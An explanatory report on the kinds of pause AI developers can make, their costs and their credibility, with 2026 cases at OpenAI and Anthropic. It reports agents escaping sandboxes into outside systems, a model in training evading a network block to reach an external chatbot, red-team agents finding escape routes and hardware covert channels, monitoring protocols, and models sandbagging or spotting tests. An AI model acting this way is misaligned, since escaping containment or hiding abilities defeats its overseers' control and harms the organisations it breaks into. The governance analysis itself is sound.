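# Training pauses and deployment pauses by AI developers, and how credible each is

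## What a developer can pause, and what makes a promise to pause credible

A pause is an AI developer's decision to stop or hold back part of its work on AI models, usually until it has better safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in 2026, and both publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. A company can pause by stopping a model's training, refusing to train anything bigger, keeping a finished model off the market, or stopping its own staff from using it, and it may do one of these while continuing its other work.

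People who announce pauses use the word loosely. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay he announced that Anthropic would put off its next big training run. The two statements are consistent if "pausing AI development" means halting the whole field, since the delay concerns one run at one company. Knowing what a developer does between having an idea for a model and selling it makes it easier to tell what a particular announcement amounts to.

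### From first experiments to general release

Before the final training run of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what existing models can do, a developer runs many experiments. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. This work takes most of the computing power, or compute, that a developer spends on research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that the company spent on research and development compute in 2024. The estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the actual calculation is probably somewhat higher, because they keep the chips busier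 than experiments do. Three companies is also a small sample, and the OpenAI figure is old for this industry. Epoch AI, the research institute that published all these estimates, calculates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Still, final runs took less than a quarter of the spending at all three companies, so a developer that halts the run behind its next named model may be halting the smaller part of its research.

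Outsiders see almost nothing of the experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending because they were listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and the OpenAI estimate ultimately comes from documents that the company showed investors and that journalists later saw.

Pretraining is the first and broadest training stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. It usually runs as one long job on one very large cluster of chips. For GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a run of 90 to 165 days. A run in the middle of those ranges, say 70,000 chips for 120 days, would use about 200 million chip-hours and cost $300–600 million at the rental prices Epoch assumed. A cluster of that size is hard to hide, and Epoch drew partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It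 is harder to tell what the chips are doing on a given day, and Epoch could say only that the run "likely" began in May and ended in September.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI made its first reasoning models largely this way, and Epoch estimates that this took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train their base models. The width of that range shows how little outsiders know about this stage. Developers can also go back and improve an existing model. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models "sometimes without major new training runs".

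Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Developers check whether a model can, for example, find software vulnerabilities or help someone make a biological weapon. Epoch's breakdown doesn't list testing separately, so its compute is presumably included in the research total. A few outsiders do get access at this stage. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave early access to ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the on-site assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce that began in November 2026.

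Then employees start using the model for practical work, which may already be risky. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety policy, staff can at this stage give a model more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Employees can also have the model work on its own successor. Customers see none of this, and no published figure separates the compute that staff use from the compute that serves customers.

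Developers usually release a model in two steps, first to selected customers and then to everyone. The compute at this stage goes to inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. According to Epoch, OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, excluding what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Anyone can check what is happening at this stage, because customers can tell whether they have access to the model.

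### Four kinds of pause

Each kind of pause stops the process at a different point.

| Kind of pause | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | A training run that has started or is ready to start, whether pretraining or RL | Experiments, other runs, and the use and sale of existing models |
| Scaling pause | All training beyond a stated level of compute or capability | Any training below that level, and the use and sale of existing models |
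| Release pause | The release of a trained model to the public or to most customers | Further training and testing of that model, and its use by staff |
| Internal-use pause | Some or all use of a model by the developer's own staff and automated systems | Training, and the sale of other models |

"Deployment pause" covers both release pauses and internal-use pauses, but companies do not use "deploy" consistently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", which excludes use by staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treated "internal deployment" as a separate stage, with a safety review before it. A promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much weaker under the 2023 definition, because the company's staff could still use the model.

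Training pauses and scaling pauses are also easy to confuse. A training pause applies to a particular run and ends when that run goes ahead, while a scaling pause bars a developer from going above a set level, so a developer could observe one for years without interrupting anything. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed something close to a scaling pause for the whole industry, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. How the level is set matters a great deal. A ceiling on compute would not have stopped OpenAI from moving from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, because GPT-5 took less training compute, as Epoch AI pointed out.

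A pause on internal use can be narrow. Anthropic is trying out a rule that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security work in the meantime.

The best-known earlier attempt to sort these things out cuts them up a little differently. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested that whenever a frontier model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause four activities:

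- development, which covers running and scheduled training runs, fine-tuning and RL, both for that model and for similar ones;
- deployment of that model and of similar ones;
- access to similar models that the developer has already released, which it should restrict;
- publication of related research, so that others cannot quickly build the same thing.

They were less sure whether developers should stop doing the related research as well. Other developers, once notified, would pause the same activities.

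In Alaga and Schuett's list, "development" is a training pause that extends to similar models, though they left open how to measure similarity. "Deployment" and "access" are both release pauses. The first holds back a model before release, and the second withdraws one already released, which is possible only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers, since nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. "Publishing research" has no counterpart among the four pauses in the table. The list has no item for use by the developer's own staff. Alaga and Schuett did want the developer to contain the failed model while investigating it, for instance by cutting it off from networks, which would rule out most ordinary office use, but they treated this as part of the investigation. That was probably natural in 2023, when models could do much less unsupervised work inside a company. I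 would expect anyone drawing up the list in late 2026 to include staff use.

### Promises, reactions and delays

News reports tend to conflate pause commitments, unpromised pauses and delays, which are very different as evidence of whether to believe a developer. A pause commitment is a developer's advance statement that it will pause if a named condition, the trigger, is met. A developer can also pause without having promised to, because something has gone wrong. A delay is a missed date, which people sometimes call a pause.

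Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the same decision in several ways. Astra was then an unreleased OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities. According to the headline, OpenAI is slowing the model's release. According to the text, OpenAI will slow development until it has the right safeguards, and "this pause in its development" could delay any future release. A White House official speaks of plans to delay the release. The article also describes the slowdown as required by OpenAI's own framework. From these few lines, a reader could conclude that OpenAI had made a commitment, slowed development or delayed a release.

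OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and to require safeguards during development too for a model that reaches "Critical". OpenAI made this commitment well before Astra existed. In September 2026, by contrast, a model in training got past a network block and reached the internet, and OpenAI reacted by stopping training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reported. That pause is evidence that OpenAI will accept some losses when an incident alarms it, but weaker evidence that it will keep a promise when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

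Some cases are mixed. When OpenAI explained its two-week pause of RL on its latest models in August 2026, it cited both the Critical threshold in its framework and rapid progress in its internal research. Anthropic's postponed run is hard to classify for a different reason. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and reports of the delay mention no earlier promise that required it. The delay is a training pause if the run was ready to start in November; otherwise, Anthropic rescheduled the run and gave a good reason.

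### Three questions to ask of a promise

A promise's credibility is how likely outsiders should think a developer is to keep it when doing so requires a sacrifice. The definition is limited to these cases because any developer can keep a promise that requires no sacrifice.

*What does the developer lose by keeping the promise?* The relevant loss is what the developer would give up from now on by pausing instead of continuing. Money already spent on a half-finished run doesn't count, because no later decision can recover it. Much of the loss is lead, the time by which a developer is ahead of its nearest rival. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has an interest in saying so, but the comparison is fair. OpenAI similarly cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

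A developer can make a pause less costly, and so easier to keep to, by planning for it. Alaga and Schuett pass on the advice that developers should decide in advance which other projects will use the idle chips, and should avoid promising release dates. But the chips then keep running, possibly on something just as risky, so a low cost can be a sign that the promise to pause didn't cover much.

If a developer releases a model it had promised to withhold, the public knows within hours, but if it quietly restarts a training run, outsiders may never find out. Epoch AI can estimate how many chips a company has from the power capacity it discloses for its data centres, but not which jobs those chips are running. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on Anthropic's delay, Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and nobody will see the real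 one. Alaga and Schuett compare four ways of arranging a pause, each monitored differently. A purely voluntary pause relies only on whistleblowers and public pressure. The other developers monitor a pause agreed by contract, an auditor monitors one where developers share an auditor, and a regulator monitors one required by law.

*Is the trigger clear enough to show when a pause is due?* In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% thought that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but "sufficiently" is vague. Alaga and Schuett wanted a high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but they also wanted to avoid missing a dangerous model, and they did not settle how to balance the two aims. OpenAI's framework is also vague. Its safety group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk and makes a recommendation, which leadership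 can approve or reject. An outsider who disagrees with the decision has no clear standard to cite against it.

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 seems to be an attempt to do better, since it would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity can at least be expressed as a number, but it is much less clear whether it tracks danger closely enough to support a promise to pause, and OpenAI wanted other evaluations alongside it.

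The last two questions depend on each other. Even if everyone can see that a developer has released a model, they can't call the release a breach unless they can tell whether the trigger for a pause had been met.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and by June its engineers use it every day but no customer has access. This is a release pause if the developer is choosing to hold the model back, rather than failing to find a market for it. It is not an internal-use pause, and training may be speeding up because the engineers have a better tool than they had in February. The developer loses sales but keeps the model's help with research, so the pause costs less than the missing revenue suggests. This model would not count as deployed as OpenAI used the term in 2023, but it would as OpenAI used it in 2026.

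A developer that stops its largest pretraining run but continues smaller ones has begun a training pause. It becomes a scaling pause only if the developer names a level of compute or capability and commits to training nothing beyond it. Judging by OpenAI's 2024 spending, work that makes up about nine-tenths of the research budget could continue during a training pause, and the chips from the large run could be moved to it. Anthropic's delay is a pause of this kind, since smaller-scale research continues inside the company, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Such a pause may still be useful, because unexpected abilities are most likely to appear in a much larger run. But an outsider would struggle to confirm that it had happened.

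If a developer says its model will come out in April, then releases it in May without giving a reason, that is an ordinary delay. A bug, a shortage of chips or a rival's launch would look the same from outside. The developer could be keeping a promise to pause if it had said beforehand that it would hold back any model that passed a certain test score, and had published results showing that this one did. Without such a trigger, calling the delay a release pause would credit the developer with caution that nobody has evidence of.

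## Halting a training run

Stopping a large training run halfway is technically routine, even though the run can use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Hardware failures often interrupt runs, and developers know how to restart them with very little loss.

At each step of pretraining, the model predicts a batch of text from its training data, the software measures the error, and an algorithm called an optimiser slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume from that point: the parameters, the optimiser's record of recent adjustments, and the run's place in the data and in its schedule. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 12 to 14 terabytes, which is very little for a company with its own data centres.

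*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run stopped 466 times over 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or eight to nine times a day. Of those stops, 419 were unplanned. Meta still counted more than 90% of the time as effective training.

An unplanned stop loses the work since the last checkpoint. If a cluster of 100,000 chips saves a checkpoint every half hour, the average loss is 15 minutes of work, or about $60,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Before a planned stop, engineers can save a fresh checkpoint and lose almost nothing. Restarting the run takes some time. If engineers have changed the software or the number of chips, the resumed run won't exactly match the original, but this rarely matters for the model's quality.

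A checkpoint is mainly useful to a developer that means to continue, though. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, and it improves noticeably during that stretch, so a developer that stops two-thirds of the way through has less than two-thirds of a finished product.

### How reinforcement learning differs

In RL, a single attempt at a task, such as fixing a bug or finding a fact on the web, can last hours and involve a virtual machine with its own files, browser and running programs. Checkpoints save the model but usually not every unfinished attempt, so a developer that stops suddenly loses some of that work, though the loss is small compared with the whole run.

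Restarting safely is the harder part. A model in pretraining only predicts text, while a model in RL may use tools that can affect other computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) counted frontier RL runs among the company's highest-risk work because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A developer that halts RL for safety reasons will therefore often want to change the training environments (the model's tasks, tools and scoring). OpenAI replaced the live internet with a stored copy of the web, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Engineers have to build and test such replacements, and the model then learns from different experience than before the pause. The main cost of an RL pause may therefore be engineering rather than chips.

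While a training run is paused, its chips can usually do other work. A developer can divide a pretraining cluster among smaller experiments. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to running the model to generate attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' requests, so those chips may be able to serve customers. But the reason for the pause can rule out some of these uses. If the problem is a weak sandbox (the isolated environment in which a model runs code), other experiments using the same sandbox may have to stop too.

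### The sunk-compute argument

People who doubt that a developer would stop a run midway often reason like this:

1. By the middle of a large run, the developer has spent a great deal of money on it.
2. Stopping the run would waste that money.
3. Developers won't waste so much money.
4. So developers won't stop a large run once it is under way.

The first premise is true. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour. That price is within the $1.50–3 range implied by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, although newer chips cost more per hour and do more work. The run costs $6 million a day and $540 million in total, and by day 60 the developer has spent $360 million. These sums are realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs in 2024, spread over several models.

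The second premise is the weak one. Suppose that on day 60 something alarms the developer, which then has these options:

| Choice on day 60 | Already spent | Still to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Finish without stopping | $360 million | $180 million |
| Stop for 14 days with the chips idle, then finish | $360 million | $264 million |
| Scrap the model and start again | $360 million | $540 million |
| Abandon the project | $360 million | Nothing |

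The developer has spent $360 million whichever option it picks, so that money is no reason to prefer one over another. Pausing for 14 days costs $84 million more than carrying on, and would cost the same $84 million on day 5. A developer further into a run has spent more, but the chip time for a pause of a given length costs it no more.

The argument is partly right, however, about scrapping the model. Starting again costs $360 million more than finishing, because the developer has to pay for the first 60 days a second time. A developer might have to do this if the fault lies in the model itself, for instance because training has taught it to break out of sandboxes. But if the bad behaviour first appeared on day 50, the developer may be able to go back to that day's checkpoint and lose only ten days of computing, worth $60 million.

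Abandoning the project also gets harder to justify as a run goes on, because the developer has less left to spend. Nobody would start a $540 million run to get a model worth $300 million. But on day 60 the developer needs to spend only another $180 million to get that model, so it should finish, other things being equal. This calculation ignores what the developer has already spent. It also gives no reason against a pause, since the developer can still finish the run afterwards.

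### What a pause costs

The $84 million for idle chips is close to a worst case. A developer that owns its chips, or rents them on a long contract, pays for most of them whether or not they run, so its loss from a pause is the work they would have done. The rental price roughly measures the value of that work. If the developer finds other jobs worth 80% as much, the loss falls to about $17 million. Such jobs should normally be easy to find, because experiments use more research compute than final runs at all three companies Epoch AI studied.

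Lost time is harder to price and may well cost more. If the finished model would have brought in an extra $10 million a day, a 14-day delay would cost about $140 million. The cost would be lower if customers bought two weeks later, and higher if they signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime. A pause may not delay the release at all if safety testing would have held it up anyway.

The company also keeps paying its staff during a pause, and some of them switch to working on safeguards. This costs little compared with the chips. If 150 engineers each cost a company $500,000 a year, moving all of them to security work for a week uses about $1.4 million of their time, which is less than the cost of six hours of the example run.

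### Why money already spent may still sway people

Managers don't always reason as the table suggests they should. People sometimes put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in, which psychologists call "escalation of commitment". Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked people to imagine running a company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar couldn't detect. A rival had just started selling a better one. Of those who answered, 85% said they would spend the rest of the money. When Arkes and Blumer asked other people whether to spend $1 million on the same inferior plane, without mentioning any earlier spending, only 17% said yes.

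Being close to the end may explain part of this. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, separately varied the money spent and the share of the project completed, and found that completion mattered more. A team on day 85 of a 90-day run might therefore be reluctant to stop, whatever the run had cost.

People also tend to put more money into a failing choice when they made it themselves. In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students divided $20 million of research money between two divisions of a company, one of which had done badly after being picked for earlier funding. Students who had picked that division themselves gave it about $13 million, while students who took over somebody else's choice gave it about $9 million. Similarly, *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), a study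 of 132 Californian banks, found that banks were more willing to write off bad loans after their senior executives had changed. *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (Guler, 2007) found that venture capital firms became less likely to drop a company the more funding rounds they had joined, even as its prospects declined.

These studies are about giving up on something, however, and a manager can pause a run without giving up on it or admitting that it was a mistake. So escalation of commitment should make developers more reluctant to scrap a model than to pause one. It could still do harm by affecting how managers interpret an ambiguous warning. A manager with $360 million invested in a run has a motive to decide that the warning is a false alarm, and then won't consider pausing.

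### OpenAI's first pause, July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

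OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It named the incident as one of its reasons, alongside Astra's hacking ability and the progress of its own research. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI later said that the pause came after the incident and served to harden its training systems, so the incident was evidently a major reason for it. Neither of OpenAI's posts on the pause gives a start or end date.

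OpenAI continued much of its work, including smaller training runs and evaluations. Forlini reported that other research and work on products for customers also continued. Many jobs involving Astra or hacking remained on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

The largest RL run stayed on hold for more than two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It is unclear how much of the run had been completed before the pause. In August OpenAI called it the "largest planned" run, which suggests that it hadn't begun, but in September the company said it had "restarted" the run. If the run hadn't begun, OpenAI had not yet used any computing on it, and the delay is not evidence of whether the company would stop a run it had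 mostly paid for.

OpenAI's condition for going ahead was also loose. In August it wanted to validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment", but it didn't name a test that the run had to pass. Four days after the restart, it published encouraging results for Astra. In tests with decoy targets, Astra never tried to attack the decoys, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried 56% of the time when its normal safeguards were off. But the larger runs that OpenAI had held back were meant to train future versions of Astra, and one version's good behaviour is only partial evidence of how the next will behave.

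OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million would pay for only two and a half days of the example run, and it doesn't include the delays, which probably cost more.

### The cost of monitoring after a restart

OpenAI also committed to spending extra compute on monitoring after the pause. Automated systems now monitor its more capable models whenever they use tools in RL or evaluations. Lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it generates, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference, though the figure varies a lot between jobs.

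The 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, not to the whole cost of training. If all of the $6 million a day in the example went to monitored inference, monitoring would add $1.2 million a day and cost as much as the 14-day pause after 70 days. Real runs also use computing power to adjust the model, so it would take longer. But over a year of training, a developer could easily spend more on monitoring than it lost by pausing.

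Monitoring also comes with a small pause commitment. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Halting the whole example cluster for an hour would cost $250,000, little enough that staff should be able to follow the rule without much difficulty, unless false alarms become very common.

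### Anthropic's paused RL environments

The day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

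Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. In response, Anthropic paused non-essential training and froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments, according to Beijing Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams.

This pause was narrower than OpenAI's. A single RL run can draw on many environments, so a developer can often remove the risky ones and keep training on the rest. The developer loses little, because the chips stay in use and the model falls behind only on the skills that the removed environments would have taught. This approach is sensible if the developer has correctly identified which environments are dangerous. The word "non-essential" also gives Anthropic a good deal of room to decide what to continue.

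### OpenAI's second pause, September and October 2026

A model in training soon got around OpenAI's new restrictions by exploiting a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups, and it reached a public chatbot outside the company. The monitoring worked better. Beijing Business Daily reported that an alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers within another three.

Reports differ on the date of the incident. A Reuters report by Singh gives 2 September, while another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), gives only the month. OpenAI gave 20 September when it announced its 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the post said that training resumed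 on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, so that date is right. The "2" in Singh's report is probably a typo for "20".

Some of the work may have stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI halted the affected run before deciding on the wider pause, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, dates that decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents involving government websites. If the wider pause began that day, rather than only becoming public then, most of the work stopped for about six days.

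The wider pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, more than the company had stopped in August. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running. KQED quotes OpenAI as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Again, OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the condition.

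During the pause, OpenAI used some of the chips to run teams of agents that searched for ways out of its own research environments. The agents ran on its models with the strongest hacking abilities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes the computing power spent on this work as "vast". The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging and authentication, and each weakness allowed limited internet access. They also found previously unknown software flaws and ways for agents to communicate through the hardware. OpenAI patched software and tightened its network restrictions before restarting, and it has reserved computing power for more of these tests.

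At least some of the computing power that OpenAI withdrew from training probably went into making the next stage of training safer, which is about the best use a developer could find for it. The pause on tool use must have either exempted security testing or not covered some very capable models.

OpenAI did not resume the run in which the incident happened. According to Beijing Business Daily, it planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task, even though the old run already penalised this sort of escape. This is the clearest case of 2026 in which a developer gave up computing it had already paid for. It deserves less weight if the run, which was training an agent on information retrieval, was small or had only just begun, because discarding it would then have cost OpenAI little.

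During the pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for the future. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI resumed its own frontier RL three days later, while still working on a framework to formalize such practices. By November, it was describing pauses in internal training as one way it paces development, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases.

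### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

The pauses so far all concerned RL, evaluations or tool use, but in November 2026 Anthropic delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks.

Anthropic had no reason to leave its chips idle during the six-week delay. Idling 100,000 chips for that long would have cost $252 million at the prices in the example. But the run hadn't started, so there was no half-finished work to protect, and the company could use the chips for experiments or customers. Because the delay was planned, Anthropic also had time to arrange this, which OpenAI did not have in July. The main harm to Anthropic was probably the lost time, and how much that mattered depends on what its rivals did in those six weeks.

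## Stopping further scaling

A scaling pause rules out a class of future models, including ones that nobody has designed yet. It lasts until somebody lifts the limit, whereas a developer can restart a single halted run whenever it likes. Anthropic's former promise to stop scaling if its safeguards fell behind was of this kind.

A developer that stops scaling also gives up its next generation of models, rather than a few weeks of chip use. This loss grows for as long as rivals are free to build their own next generation.

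A scaling pause also needs a measure that defines what counts as "further" scaling. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the finished model's test results, and how well the model predicts text. A developer could stay within a limit on any one of these and still build more capable models.

### The six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't sign. AI ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret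 Mitchell objected that the letter ignored existing misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats.

No leading developer announced a pause in response to the letter, but GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for roughly a year, about twice as long as the pause the letter proposed. No model since has led for even a third as long. This is poor evidence of restraint, since rivals may have needed a year to catch up, and the models that overtook GPT-4 in 2024 were probably in training well before then. But it shows how hard it would have been to tell from releases alone whether developers were observing a six-month pause.

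Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because developers couldn't have done much with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. (Alignment is the work of making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.) By contrast, the campaign group PauseAI argues in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that people should start early because a treaty could take years to negotiate. PauseAI also rejects the six-month term and wants the pause to last until there is broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely.

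PauseAI's proposal is more specific than "more powerful than GPT-4" and would cover large, general models that have more than 10^12 parameters, take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or are likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and training compute is usually measured by the number of FLOP in a training run.

### Limiting training compute

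A developer can calculate a training run's compute before starting it, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. This makes compute a convenient basis for a limit. But a compute limit weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute.

Suppose a government caps every training run at 10^26 FLOP, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. After *t* years, a developer that trains at the cap gets a model that would have needed 2^*t* times that much compute when the cap began.

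| Years since the cap began | Compute allowed | Compute the same model would have needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3 | 10^26 FLOP | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5 | 10^26 FLOP | 32 × 10^26 FLOP |

The yearly doubling comes from EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds*, an unsigned wiki page, so the figure is best treated as an illustration. A smaller gain would only slow the process. At 1.5 times a year, models at the cap would still have the equivalent of about 7.6 times the original compute after five years. With yearly doubling, the government would have to halve the cap every year to hold capability steady, lowering it to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by year five.

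These gains come from better methods, which researchers find through smaller experiments. A cap on single runs would still allow those experiments.

Another question is what counts towards the total. A developer could train a model up to the cap and improve it afterwards. *Beyond Compute* gives the example of fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, which adds abilities without expensive retraining. The paper also notes that specialised systems, such as tools for biological design, need far less compute than large language models. A rule could count RL and fine-tuning towards the cap, but it would also have to specify how to treat training data that another large model generated.

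For these reasons, LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a way to update it. That seems right, but a filter is much weaker than a scaling pause because it only identifies which models deserve attention and doesn't restrict whether a developer may train them.

### Limiting test results

People worry about what models can do, so a limit on capabilities is the most direct option. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests tracking a combined score such as Epoch AI's index, perhaps with more weight on risky abilities like automating AI research. It also suggests including some private tests to make the score harder to game.

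PauseAI concedes that it is hard to predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a developer may learn that a model is over the limit only after building it. The developer then has a valuable product that it must lock away or delete. A cautious developer could test the model repeatedly during training and stop early. But some abilities appear only after later training draws them out, so a partly trained model can pass tests that the finished model would fail.

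A developer could also train its model to do badly on tests on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by having automated auditors review the company's research. It would be harder to catch a model that recognises a test and holds back without being asked to.

Tests also go out of date. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores stop rising even if their abilities keep improving, so a limit set as a test score can no longer distinguish one model from the next. Testers can also only look for dangers they have thought of.

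### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by perplexity, a measure less tied to particular tasks.

A language model reads text in tokens. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability that it gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the actual second token, and so on through a text of n tokens, then:

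log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Log-perplexity is the model's average loss per token, measured in nats, and lower values mean better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. For example, a log-perplexity of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

Pachocki published OpenAI's internal scores from GPT-3.5 onwards and the abilities that appeared as those scores fell. The table also shows the geometric mean probability of the correct token implied by each score.

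| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 (recent models) | Over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Unknown |

The mathematical abilities appeared abruptly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. After an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions came one after another in a single Slack thread.

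Pachocki expects something similar between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and wrote that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. AI systems could start finding fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research will keep up.

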